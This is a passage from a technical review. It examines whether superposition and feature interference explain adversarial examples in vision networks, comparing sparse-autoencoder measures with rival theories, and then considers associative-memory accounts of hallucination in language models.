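The PGD increase could also have other causes. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has already made an error, which may push the activations far outside their normal range. If an activation vector merely becomes longer, all its projections grow in proportion and more of them pass the autoencoder's thresholds, even if no features overlap. Comparing the attacked activations with clean ones stretched to the same length would show how much of the increase comes from this. Leavitt and Morcos found that, in their networks, adversarial changes to an image increased the dimensionality of early-layer activations more than blur, noise and similar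 corruptions did. Attacks therefore seem to disturb the early layers unusually broadly, but dimensionality doesn't measure the number of active features, and the largest effect in ResNet18 was in the last stage.

### Counting features by their share of activity

Bereska and colleagues estimate the number of features from how a sparse autoencoder's activity is distributed. They run many inputs through the network and add up how strongly each learned feature responds. If p_i is feature i's share of the total, the number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

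F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

They measure superposition as F/m, where F is the effective number of features and m is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, so rare and weak features add little to the count.

They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so any ratio above 1 would be a sign of superposition. But a ratio below 1 doesn't rule superposition out, because F depends only on the features' shares of activity and not on how much they overlap. Suppose five features share a plane, and one has 92% of the activity while the others have 2% each. F is then about 1.5 and the ratio is 0.74, even though five directions in two dimensions have to overlap.

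To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 small models that compress 20 known features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. They calculated superposition from each model's weights, then estimated it again using only an autoencoder trained on the activations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, which is good evidence that the method can recover relative feature counts where the features are simple and linear. But sparsity drives both quantities, as in the attack experiments on small models, and this makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The validation also didn't test whether the count predicts how much harm the overlaps do.

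They also varied the size of the autoencoder. As it grew, the count levelled off if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak, because the autoencoder divided the same features more and more finely. They therefore recommend using the measure only to compare networks analysed with identical settings.

### More features in some networks, fewer in others

Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to adversarial training with PGD. They used MLPs (fully connected networks), convolutional networks and ResNet-18. The tasks were to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes from two to ten, the network width and the strength of the attacks used in training.

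| Setting | Change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| MLPs and convolutional networks, 2 classes | Increase, up to twice the original number |
| MLPs and convolutional networks, 3 classes | Increase with weak attacks, decrease with strong ones |
| MLPs and convolutional networks, 10 classes | Decrease, by up to 60% |
| One-layer networks with 8 units or filters | Decrease, whatever the number of classes |
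| One-layer networks with 512 units or 64 filters | Increase, even with 10 classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Decrease, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Increase, up to four times the original number |

When ResNet-18 had a quarter of its normal width, the increase in its late layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues conclude that there are two regimes. In the abundance regime, the network has capacity to spare for its task and becomes robust by adding features. In the scarcity regime, it lacks that capacity and drops features instead, as the superposition account predicts.

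Each network's slope is the change in its feature count per unit of attack strength, divided by the original count. Attack strength ran from 0 to 0.3, so a slope of 1 means 30% more features at the strongest attack. Each step up in the number of classes, from 2 to 3 to 5 to 10, lowered the slope by about 0.75, a difference of about 22% of the original feature count at the strongest attack. In one-layer networks, widening the layer from 8 to 512 units raised the slope by about 0.9.

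The slopes for ResNet-18 are much larger and harder to interpret, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size. The slopes approach 80 at double width, which would mean roughly 25 times the original number of features at an attack strength of 0.3, but no layer's feature count grew more than fourfold in the reported results. The ResNet attacks may have been much weaker than 0.3, in which case these slopes aren't comparable with the others.

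The fitting method may also bias the slopes upward. Bereska and colleagues pooled feature counts from clean and attacked images, and they attacked each network at the strength used in its training. Attacks can activate extra features by themselves, as the PGD figures for ResNet18 suggest, so a slope could be positive even if the count on clean images had not changed. They report that the gap between clean and attacked counts was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial, and they have no explanation for the variation. Straight lines also fit the three-class results poorly, since those counts rise and then fall.

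Even so, the results are strong evidence that adversarial training does not always lower this count. The decreases of up to 60% and increases of up to fourfold are too large to dismiss as noise, and they depend on capacity in a fairly regular way. It is less certain that they are changes in superposition.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Reconstruction error depends mostly on how many directions the autoencoder needs for each input, while the entropy count depends on how evenly activity is distributed over all inputs. The two can change in opposite directions even when there is no superposition. If a layer with 100 dimensions has 20 orthogonal features that are all active on every input, an autoencoder limited to eight directions per input makes large errors, and the effective number of features is about 20. If the layer instead has 100 orthogonal features, with one active on each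 input and all active equally often, the same autoencoder makes no errors and the count is 100. The second case would appear to have less superposition than the first by the reconstruction test and more by the entropy count, although neither has any.

The two studies may also conflict because their networks differed in spare capacity. The ResNet18 networks of Gorton and Lewis had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes and may have had little, while those of Bereska and colleagues had to distinguish only CIFAR-10's ten and may have had plenty. If so, both studies could be right about their own networks. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the conflict comes from the networks or from the measures.

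In their survey, Shi and colleagues say that untested confounds limit what lower reconstruction error can show about feature counts and interference. They also caution against reading the entropy count as the network's own allocation of capacity without accounting for the autoencoder's errors. They conclude that controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, but that researchers still don't know how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

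### Faults of sparse autoencoders

Both measures treat an autoencoder's learned features as the network's features. This is often inaccurate, and the errors can look like changes in superposition.

One fault is splitting, in which the autoencoder replaces a single feature with several narrower ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data drawn from two clusters, in which a set of 1,000 randomly constructed directions scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best set of two. Splitting inflates the entropy count. If every feature splits into two equally active halves, F doubles even though the network hasn't changed.

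Another fault is absorption, in which a general feature stays off whenever a more specific one is active. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "poodle" along two orthogonal directions, w_1 and w_2. A picture of a poodle activates both. The autoencoder can reduce its activity by learning a single poodle direction, w_1 + w_2, and leaving its dog feature off for poodles. It still reconstructs every picture perfectly, but its two learned directions have a cosine of 0.71, compared with zero for the network's own. Measuring the overlaps between an autoencoder's directions could therefore indicate interference where there is none, which limits its value as an improvement on both studies.

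Autoencoders with too few directions tend to merge features that occur together, which lowers the feature count. Autoencoders also vary between training runs. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of one autoencoder's directions matched a direction in a second autoencoder, which was trained on the same model from a different random start. A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out any of these faults, and the error includes parts of the activations that may not consist of sparse features. Shi and colleagues also note that the geometric minimum on total overlap implies no minimum for an autoencoder's error.

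These faults would matter less if they affected ordinary and robust networks equally. But adversarial training may change how strongly features respond or how often they occur together, and either could alter how the autoencoder splits and merges them. A change in the scale of the activations could have a similar effect, because a fixed penalty on activity removes more features when activations are small. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by standardizing the activations first. Rescaling or rotating the activations of a single network would be a useful check, since the measured superposition should stay the same.

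### Feature counts and harmful overlap

Even a perfect feature count would not fully answer the main question, because the same number of features can overlap in more or less harmful ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* gives an example with three classes in a plane. Classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 points halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with both, so changing the evidence for class 3 doesn't help the attacker. If it points along (0.71, −0.71) instead, reducing that evidence does help. In a linear classifier that writes and reads each class along the same direction, a perturbation of the same size can then move the gap between the first two classes' scores 1.41 times as far as in the first arrangement.

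A network in the abundance regime could therefore add features and still reduce harmful interference. The new features might overlap mainly with features that have little influence on the answer, or they might make the right answer less dependent on any single feature. Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder jointly on an ordinary network and a robust one, which could show whether the robust network has added features or replaced fragile ones. To tell whether harmful interference fell, researchers would also have to measure how far an attacker can move each readout that affects the answer.

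The number of dimensions matters as well as the number of features. Bereska and colleagues divide the number of features by the number of neurons, but a network may use far fewer dimensions than it has neurons. When Stevinson and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between class overlaps and an attack's effect on bystander classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation describes the pattern of an attack's effects rather than its success, but it suggests that classes can become crowded even inside a wide layer.

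Research on rank suggests that adversarial training also reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. If so, a lower feature count may not mean less crowding. A network that went from 1,000 features in 100 dimensions to 500 features in 50 would still have ten features per dimension. Dividing the feature count by the fixed number of neurons would make superposition appear to have halved, and the reconstruction error could also fall.

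## Other explanations of adversarial examples

Several theories explain adversarial examples without superposition, and most are older than the interference account. Some are rival explanations, while others describe much the same effect in different terms. A network can also be fragile for more than one reason.

### Many small changes in a linear model

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Take a model that multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best attack moves every input by ε in the direction that its weight favours. The output then changes by

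ε × u × d

where u is the average absolute weight. The effect grows in proportion to d, although no single input changes by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with √d. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the attack can be up to 28 times as strong as random noise.

This argument led to FGSM. With ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, FGSM raised a logistic regression's error at telling 3s and 7s apart from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Adding random noise of the same size to that network's training data barely helped, but adversarial training cut its error on attacked digits to 17.9%.

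Adversarial examples don't always come from superposition. The logistic regression has them, even though it has no hidden layer and therefore no hidden features that could overlap. In the linear calculation from the theory section, overlap only magnified an effect that an attacker could produce without it. Linear summation is therefore the more general explanation, and interference is one thing that makes the effect worse. Stevinson and colleagues likewise present their account as a refinement of the linear explanation, in which linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

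*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the network was significantly less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This rules out a strict version of the explanation. But a function made of many linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall if its slope changes little from one piece to the next, and proofs about random networks show that this can happen.

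### Untrained networks and high dimensions

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks with random weights whose layers shrink from input to output. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x, a change of length about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, is enough to flip the output. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 0.26% of the length of the image vector, ignoring constant factors. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the same case for convolutional networks.

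*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step suffices for a wide range of layer widths, with inputs scaled to length √d.

1. The output is typically around 1 in size, because the random contributions of the neurons mostly cancel.
2. The gradient also has a length of around 1, whatever the value of d.
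3. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, even though some ReLUs switch on or off along the way.

A step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to change the output's sign, and it is tiny compared with an input of length √d.

These random networks have learned nothing, so their fragility can't come from storing too many features. Overlap between neurons isn't necessary either. In the two-layer case, Daniely and Schacham's theorem covers hidden layers with far fewer neurons than inputs, and random weight vectors are then almost orthogonal. The d input numbers don't count as features in superposition, even though they overlap once the network compresses them into fewer dimensions, because superposition requires that features be recoverable and no later layer could recover them all. The proofs are limited, though, because a random network has no correct answers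 that a perturbation could turn into errors. They show that networks are fragile before training, but not how much of that fragility remains afterward.

Other theories attribute adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry. In some idealized distributions, almost every point lies close to the boundary between classes, so no classifier could be robust. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), real images don't meet the assumptions of these proofs because each class occupies too small a part of the space. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of 15 between resolutions of 64 and 400. If those figures are pixels per side, the attack's L2 norm rose by about 60% while the image's norm grew roughly sixfold, so the attack shrank to about a quarter of its former size relative to the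 image.

Interference doesn't predict this trend by itself, because adding pixels doesn't necessarily change the number of features per dimension. It could still contribute if extra pixels gave an attacker more ways to move the features. The experiments don't establish whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

### Predictive but brittle patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to the input. Images contain useful features that are not robust, such as faint patterns that people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using them.

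In their best-known experiment, they took ordinary images and randomly chose a target class for each, such as "cat" for an image of a dog. They altered each image slightly until a standard network classified it as the target class, then gave it that label. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

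| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, target label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, where every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will get clean images wrong, so the new networks must have learned a good deal from the attacks themselves. Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of robust features can account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version.

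In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that pushed an image toward the target class for one network while keeping ten separately trained networks on the correct answer. These attacks fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a new one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD. A network trained on them learned nothing useful, scoring 2.5% on clean images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

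Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would resist changes of 0.9 per pixel, but the trained network failed at changes of 0.01 because it had memorized the wrong labels. Brittle patterns in the data distribution can't explain this failure. Superposition could still be involved, since memorizing about 1,000 exceptions might take many features.

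Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks, which don't transfer between models, also don't provide useful training data, as their theory would predict. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised image classification.

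Brittle data and interference can both contribute to adversarial examples in the same network. A network that stores many brittle patterns has more features to fit into the same space, and Elimadi used this to explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. The theories differ over what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the feature's relation to the label and to the changes an attacker may make. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on its overlap with the directions that decide the class.

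The mislabelled-image experiment can't settle this. In the linear classifier from the narrow-layer section, attacks toward class t from random sources share one pattern, the overlap of each class's direction with w_t. That pattern is largest at t, because a unit direction overlaps most with itself. A new linear classifier that learned these patterns would get clean inputs right, but it would also do so if the class directions were orthogonal. This calculation doesn't cover the fixed-label version of the experiment, where the visible class also predicts the label.

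### Large singular values and low rank

The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch a change in its input. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites several works that link large singular values to fragility, because such values let small input changes grow from layer to layer. Stevinson and colleagues cite related work on low-rank weights that attributes fragility to exploding singular values and poor conditioning.

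This account includes part of the interference explanation. When the feature directions in W have length one and are evenly spread, every singular value equals √(n/m), the factor by which overlap magnifies an attack. Singular values can also be large for reasons unrelated to overlap, such as long weight vectors.

Singular values leave out some of what interference explains. They limit the worst attack on the layer as a whole, but we need the overlaps between directions to tell which classes it threatens. In the earlier example of three classes in a plane, moving the third direction made an attack between the first two classes 1.41 times as strong, even though the singular values were √2 and 1 in both arrangements.

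### Feature purification

In Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020), fragility comes from gradient descent. Their inputs are sparse combinations of n features, with about k active at a time, and the label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of all the features. The feature directions are orthogonal, so the features don't overlap. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network still produces many neurons with weights of roughly this form:

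v_j ≈ w_j + c Σ_{i≠j} s_i w_i

Here s_i is +1 or −1, depending on whether feature i counts for or against the label, and c is of order k/n. The neuron responds mostly to feature j, but also slightly to every other feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call this extra part a dense mixture.

Suppose n is 10,000, k is 20 and c is 0.002, ignoring constant factors. A clean input of length 1 has 20 active features of mixed signs, so the mixture typically adds about 0.002 to the neuron's reading. An attack of length 0.1, spread over all 10,000 features with signs chosen to match, adds c × √n × 0.1 = 0.02, ten times as much as the clean input. The active neurons also all move the output in the same direction.

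The mixture forms because its direction correlates with the label at every training step. It hardly affects clean inputs, so removing it would barely reduce the loss in ordinary training. The theorem holds even with unlimited training data and weight decay. The mixture also doesn't depend on the network's random starting point, so the same attack works on separately trained networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li chose orthogonal features partly to show that correlation between features wasn't the cause of adversarial examples. Their mechanism is still very close to interference, because the neurons' input weights overlap with the wrong features even though the features are orthogonal. This crosstalk occurs without superposition, and extra dimensions wouldn't remove it.

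The two accounts differ more over adversarial training. If interference causes adversarial examples, a robust network should drop or rearrange features. Allen-Zhu and Li say that it keeps its features and cleans each one slightly, which they call purification. In their experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights changed direction only moderately during adversarial training, with a cosine of around 0.8 or more between the weights before and after. ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. This is decent evidence for purification, but they started from networks already trained on clean images, which makes large changes less likely. The result also doesn't rule out interference, because small changes to many weights could reduce harmful overlaps between features.

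### Should narrow, deep networks be more fragile?

Researchers have disagreed about whether the interference account predicts how a network's shape affects its robustness. One critic reasoned that narrow layers should have more superposition, so deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of equal size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022.

A defender of the account replied that it does not predict this, because two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition. The critic answered that if a layer has to carry a given amount of information about an input, a thinner layer must carry more information per neuron.

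Both arguments depend on how features are divided among layers. Suppose a network has 1,000 features and 500 neurons. If each layer stores only its own share of the features, there are two features per neuron, whatever the network's shape. If every layer must carry all 1,000, two layers of 250 neurons have four features per neuron and ten layers of 50 have twenty. Extra layers also add thresholds that can remove crosstalk and steps at which errors can grow. The finding by Huang and colleagues therefore counts against the simple claim that narrow networks are fragile, but it is only weak evidence against interference as a cause of adversarial examples.

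### Six phenomena that superposition might explain

Gorton and Lewis list six known facts about adversarial examples and suggest that superposition is enough to explain all of them. Explaining known facts is easier than predicting new ones, so the last column gives a further prediction that could follow from the interference account. Stevinson and colleagues developed the explanation of transfer.

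| Known fact | Explanation by interference | Rival explanation | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | Attackers move features that overlap with the target | Small changes add up, even without hidden features | Fragility rises with features per dimension |
| Attacks look like noise | They combine many unrelated features | They change thousands of pixels slightly, or follow a dense mixture | The noise matches the measured overlaps |
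| Attacks transfer between networks | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | Networks learn the same brittle patterns or dense mixture | Transfer rises with the similarity of the overlaps |
| Adversarial training is costly and lowers clean accuracy | Less superposition means less capacity | Networks give up useful but brittle patterns | None that clearly separates it from its rivals |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Each neuron can represent one feature | Training removes brittle patterns or purifies neurons | Interpretability improves only where overlap falls |
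| Mislabelled attacked images teach correct labels | Attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features | Attacks contain useful brittle patterns | None that clearly separates it from its rivals |

The prediction about fragility had good support in small models but little in the image networks with narrow layers. The prediction about noise had partial support in those image networks.

The competing theory has also made a successful prediction about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled attacked images made with a ResNet-50, and the architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often. Comparable evidence for interference exists only in artificial tasks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks made on robust classifiers transfer better than attacks made on standard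 ones. Both theories can explain this. A robust network might rely on patterns that more networks share, or the smaller overlaps between its features might force the attacker to add more real evidence for the target.

The extra capacity that adversarial training requires doesn't favour any one explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer when they trained it on adversarial examples, and Allen-Zhu and Li proved that some simple models can't be robust on the task they studied. So researchers knew about the need for capacity long before anyone explained it by superposition.

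The prediction about interpretability is more useful because evidence could show it to be false. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some networks. If those networks also became easier to interpret while the overlap between their features grew, Gorton and Lewis's explanation would be wrong for those networks.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

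The logistic regression and the modular-addition network already show that a model can be fragile without superposition. To find out how much superposition contributes, researchers could start from Allen-Zhu and Li's task, where dense mixtures make the network fragile without any overlap between features. They could then add features while keeping the layer's width, the number of active features and the attack budget fixed, measure each neuron's dense mixture, and check whether fragility grows by more than the mixture explains.

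Researchers could also test the interference explanation by comparing Nakkiran's attacks with ordinary PGD in a network whose feature overlaps they can measure. If interference causes both, each should change the overlapping features, and Nakkiran's should rely on overlaps that other networks don't share. An attack that worked without changing the overlapping features would need another explanation.

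One could also look at attacks that stay close to natural data. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on superposed features to leave the range of natural inputs, because ordinary images don't activate features in the combinations an attacker needs. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work in which Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples within that range. If those attacks activate no more interfering features than clean images do, interference is unlikely to be why they work.

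## Theories of hallucination as interference in a full memory

Unlike adversarial examples, which someone has to search for, hallucinations occur when language models answer ordinary questions. If interference causes hallucinations, crosstalk must sometimes become large without an attacker. Theories of associative memory describe one way this could happen. An associative memory is a network that returns a stored item when given a cue, such as "Paris" for "capital of France". Every stored item contributes to the crosstalk, so it grows as the memory fills.

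### Facts as a sum of products

Suppose fact i pairs a cue, written along a key direction u_i, with an answer, written along a value direction v_i. All these directions have length one. A memory can store P facts in a single weight matrix by adding up one product per fact:

W = v_1 u_1ᵀ + … + v_P u_Pᵀ

Multiplying W by a key recalls the answer:

W u_i = v_i + Σ_{j≠i} (u_j · u_i) v_j

The first term is the correct answer. Each other term is another fact's answer, scaled by the overlap between that fact's key and the cue. Orthogonal keys would remove this crosstalk, but an m-dimensional space can contain only m of them.

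This looks like the readout equation for features. Sparsity protects that readout because a feature that is absent from the input contributes no crosstalk. Stored facts, however, are always present in the weights, so all P of them take part in every recall.

### The Hopfield network

The classic example is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. It has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and stores P patterns of N bits. Each pattern is both key and value, so a damaged copy can serve as the cue for the full pattern. If x_i(p) is bit i of pattern p, the weight between units i and j is

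w_ij = (1/N) Σ_p x_i(p) x_j(p)

During recall, each unit adds up its weighted inputs from the other units and takes the sign of the total. If the network starts in one of its stored patterns, the total for each unit is the correct bit plus crosstalk from the other patterns. The textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* works out the size of this crosstalk for random patterns. It is a sum of about NP random signs, each divided by N, so its standard deviation is √(NP)/N, or

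√(P/N)

A bit flips only if the crosstalk has the opposite sign and is larger than 1. For large N and P, the crosstalk follows a normal distribution, and the probability of an error is ½[1 − erf(√(N/2P))], where erf is the error function. With 1,000 units, this gives:

| Stored patterns | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Chance that a bit flips in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 4 in a million |
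| 138 | 0.37 | 0.36% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 1.3% |

An error rate of 0.36% means about four wrong bits in a pattern of 1,000, but those bits feed into the next round of updates and make further errors more likely. Kleinfeld (2022), in *Recurrent neuronal networks*, puts the limit for recall at P/N ≈ 0.138. Recall fails completely just above this ratio, even though the network still recalls patterns with only a few wrong bits just below it.

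Crosstalk can ruin a memory well before its weights run out of room for information. The 138 patterns contain 138,000 bits, and the network has about 500,000 distinct weights, so it stores less than 0.3 bits per weight.

### Blends of stored patterns

A Hopfield network can also settle into spurious states, which nobody stored. Kleinfeld works through the simplest blend of stored patterns, in which each bit takes the value that at least two of three patterns share. If the patterns were records of three people, the blend would take each entry by majority vote and could match none of them.

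A bit of the blend differs from the first pattern only when the other two patterns both disagree with the first, which happens a quarter of the time. The blend therefore matches each of the three patterns in 75% of its bits. Its overlap with each one, as a fraction of N, is 0.75 − 0.25 = 1/2, so the total input to unit i is

½ x_i(1) + ½ x_i(2) + ½ x_i(3) + crosstalk

Without the crosstalk, this always has the same sign as the majority, so the blend is stable. Stability alone therefore doesn't distinguish the blend from a genuine memory.

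These blends are most common when the memory is nearly empty. Where the three patterns disagree, the input is only 1/2, so half as much crosstalk can flip a bit as in a stored pattern. Blends of three are stable only up to a P/N of about 0.03. Above 0.138, the network gets stuck in states that don't resemble any small group of stored patterns. In this model, then, a plausible mixture of a few real memories is not a symptom of overload.

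### Sharper recall and emergent memories

Newer models, called dense associative memories, reduce crosstalk without changing the patterns. They compare the current state with each stored pattern and raise the match to a power, which makes weak matches count for much less. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of random patterns such a memory can hold. With 1,000 units and a tolerance of about 1% errors, the formula gives 151 patterns for the Hopfield network and about 50,000 for the next higher power. If an exponential replaces the power, capacity grows as 2^(N/2), where N is the number of units.

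Storing the extra patterns still requires more weights. Fifty thousand patterns of 1,000 bits contain 50 million bits, and the higher-power network needs a weight for every group of three units, or about 166 million weights. A sharper readout can remove interference, but it doesn't let a memory hold more information than its weights can store.

*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* describes a dense memory that keeps all its stored patterns and also creates new ones. Each stored pattern attracts only states within a fixed radius. Where several of these regions overlap, the average of their patterns can also become a stable state, which the paper calls an emergent memory.

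Suppose, for example, that the memory stores the points 0 and 1 on a line, and each attracts states within a distance of 0.8. A cue at 0.1 is within reach of 0 only, so the memory returns 0. A cue at 0.3 is within reach of both, so the memory returns 0.5, which it never stored, even though 0 is the nearest stored point. Both stored points remain retrievable. If the radius were below 0.5, the memory would no longer return 0.5, and if it were above 1, the memory would no longer return 0 or 1.

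The paper likens emergent memories to hallucinations partly because the system can still recall the true facts from other cues. Emergent memories can appear with only two stored patterns, so the memory doesn't have to be full. When the researchers stored compressed versions of 40 small photographs, the memory kept all 40 and added new images, many of them plausible but blurry.

The researchers did not test this analogy on a language model. There is also reason to doubt that it applies to transformers, whose attention corresponds to a recall rule that uses an exponential. The paper proves that this rule does not create emergent memories alongside intact originals. It blends stored patterns only by merging them, and the originals can then no longer be retrieved. A memory that uses this rule therefore wouldn't hallucinate about a fact that it can also recall correctly.

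Image generators provide some evidence from larger networks. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports spurious states in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It doesn't claim that these states are mixtures of training images.

### Fact storage in transformer weights

A language model has to pick its answer from a fixed list of tokens, which makes recall easier than reproducing a whole pattern. The score of a candidate answer y for cue i is

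v_y · W u_i = Σ_j (v_y · v_j)(u_j · u_i)

For the correct answer, one term equals 1. Each of the other terms is a product of two overlaps. With random directions, each overlap is typically 1/√m in size, so the product is about 1/m, and P such terms add up to crosstalk of around

√P / m

The crosstalk therefore stays small as long as P is well below m², the number of weights in W. Suppose m is 1,000 and the memory holds 20,000 facts, each with its own answer. The crosstalk then has a standard deviation of 0.14, and fewer than 1% of recalls return a wrong answer. With 100,000 facts, the standard deviation rises to 0.32 and about 90% of recalls fail. Orthogonal keys would eliminate crosstalk but limit the memory to 1,000 facts.

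In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that this construction can store a number of facts proportional to m², up to logarithmic factors. They prove a similar result for a two-layer network, which in effect raises the key overlaps to a power, as dense memories do. They also trained small transformers to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. The number of facts these models could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to their parameter count.

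These results complicate the idea that overlap causes hallucination. Below its capacity, a memory with overlapping keys can return the correct answer to every question, because crosstalk never raises a wrong answer's score above the correct one's. Overlap also lets the memory store so many facts.

The proof for a single matrix requires every fact to have a different answer. If c facts share an answer, that answer has crosstalk of about √(c/m) on unrelated questions. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, an answer shared by 100 facts would have crosstalk of at least 0.32, compared with 0.14 for an unshared one. The memory's wrong answers should therefore tend to be ones that many facts share.

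Nichani and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however a model arranges its memory. Suppose each question has 1,024 equally likely answers, so each fact takes 10 bits. A memory of one million bits can hold at most 100,000 facts. The best strategy is to store the facts that come up most often, and the model can only guess at the rest.

Overlap can't explain one kind of hallucination found in a simplified transformer. Early in training, the model learned which answers fit each relation before it learned anything about the subjects. Asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would name the capital of a random country. The proof that this stage occurs assumes orthogonal directions, so there is no crosstalk between tokens, and the model later learns the correct answers. The same stage appeared in experiments with random, overlapping directions.

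Overlap may also make facts harder to learn. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analyse a one-layer transformer that must find one marked token in a sequence and recall its label. With fewer dimensions, the token directions overlap more and the model uses its parameters more efficiently, but it needs more training examples, especially when sequences are long. Their analysis, which covers only the first few steps of training, suggests that a model could have room for a fact and enough data to identify it, yet fail to learn it because other tokens add noise to the training signal.

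### Why an optimal memory accepts false statements

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask how well any memory of limited size, whatever its geometry, can separate facts from non-facts. They imagine a huge collection of plausible statements, of which a tiny, random fraction are facts. A model receives the facts, stores a limited number of bits about them, and gives any statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. Because the facts are random, like telephone numbers, the model can't infer them from patterns.

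Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. The theorem says that, as facts become a vanishing fraction of all statements, the memory needed per fact is at least

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ_s μ_K(s) log₂(μ_K(s) / μ_N(s))

where s runs over the possible scores. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. The theorem also says that some memory comes arbitrarily close to this minimum.

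A counting argument explains the simplest case, in which the model accepts or rejects each statement and must accept every fact. Suppose that in any given state the memory accepts a fraction q of all statements. The chance that n random facts all fall within that fraction is about qⁿ. To have a suitable state for every possible set of facts, the memory needs at least (1/q)ⁿ states, which takes n log₂(1/q) bits. With b bits per fact, it must therefore accept a fraction of at least

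q = 2^(−b)

of the non-facts. At 10 bits per fact, that is about one in a thousand. If there are a million facts among a trillion plausible statements, the model accepts about a billion false ones. It would need about 20 bits per fact to bring the number of false statements down to the number of true ones.

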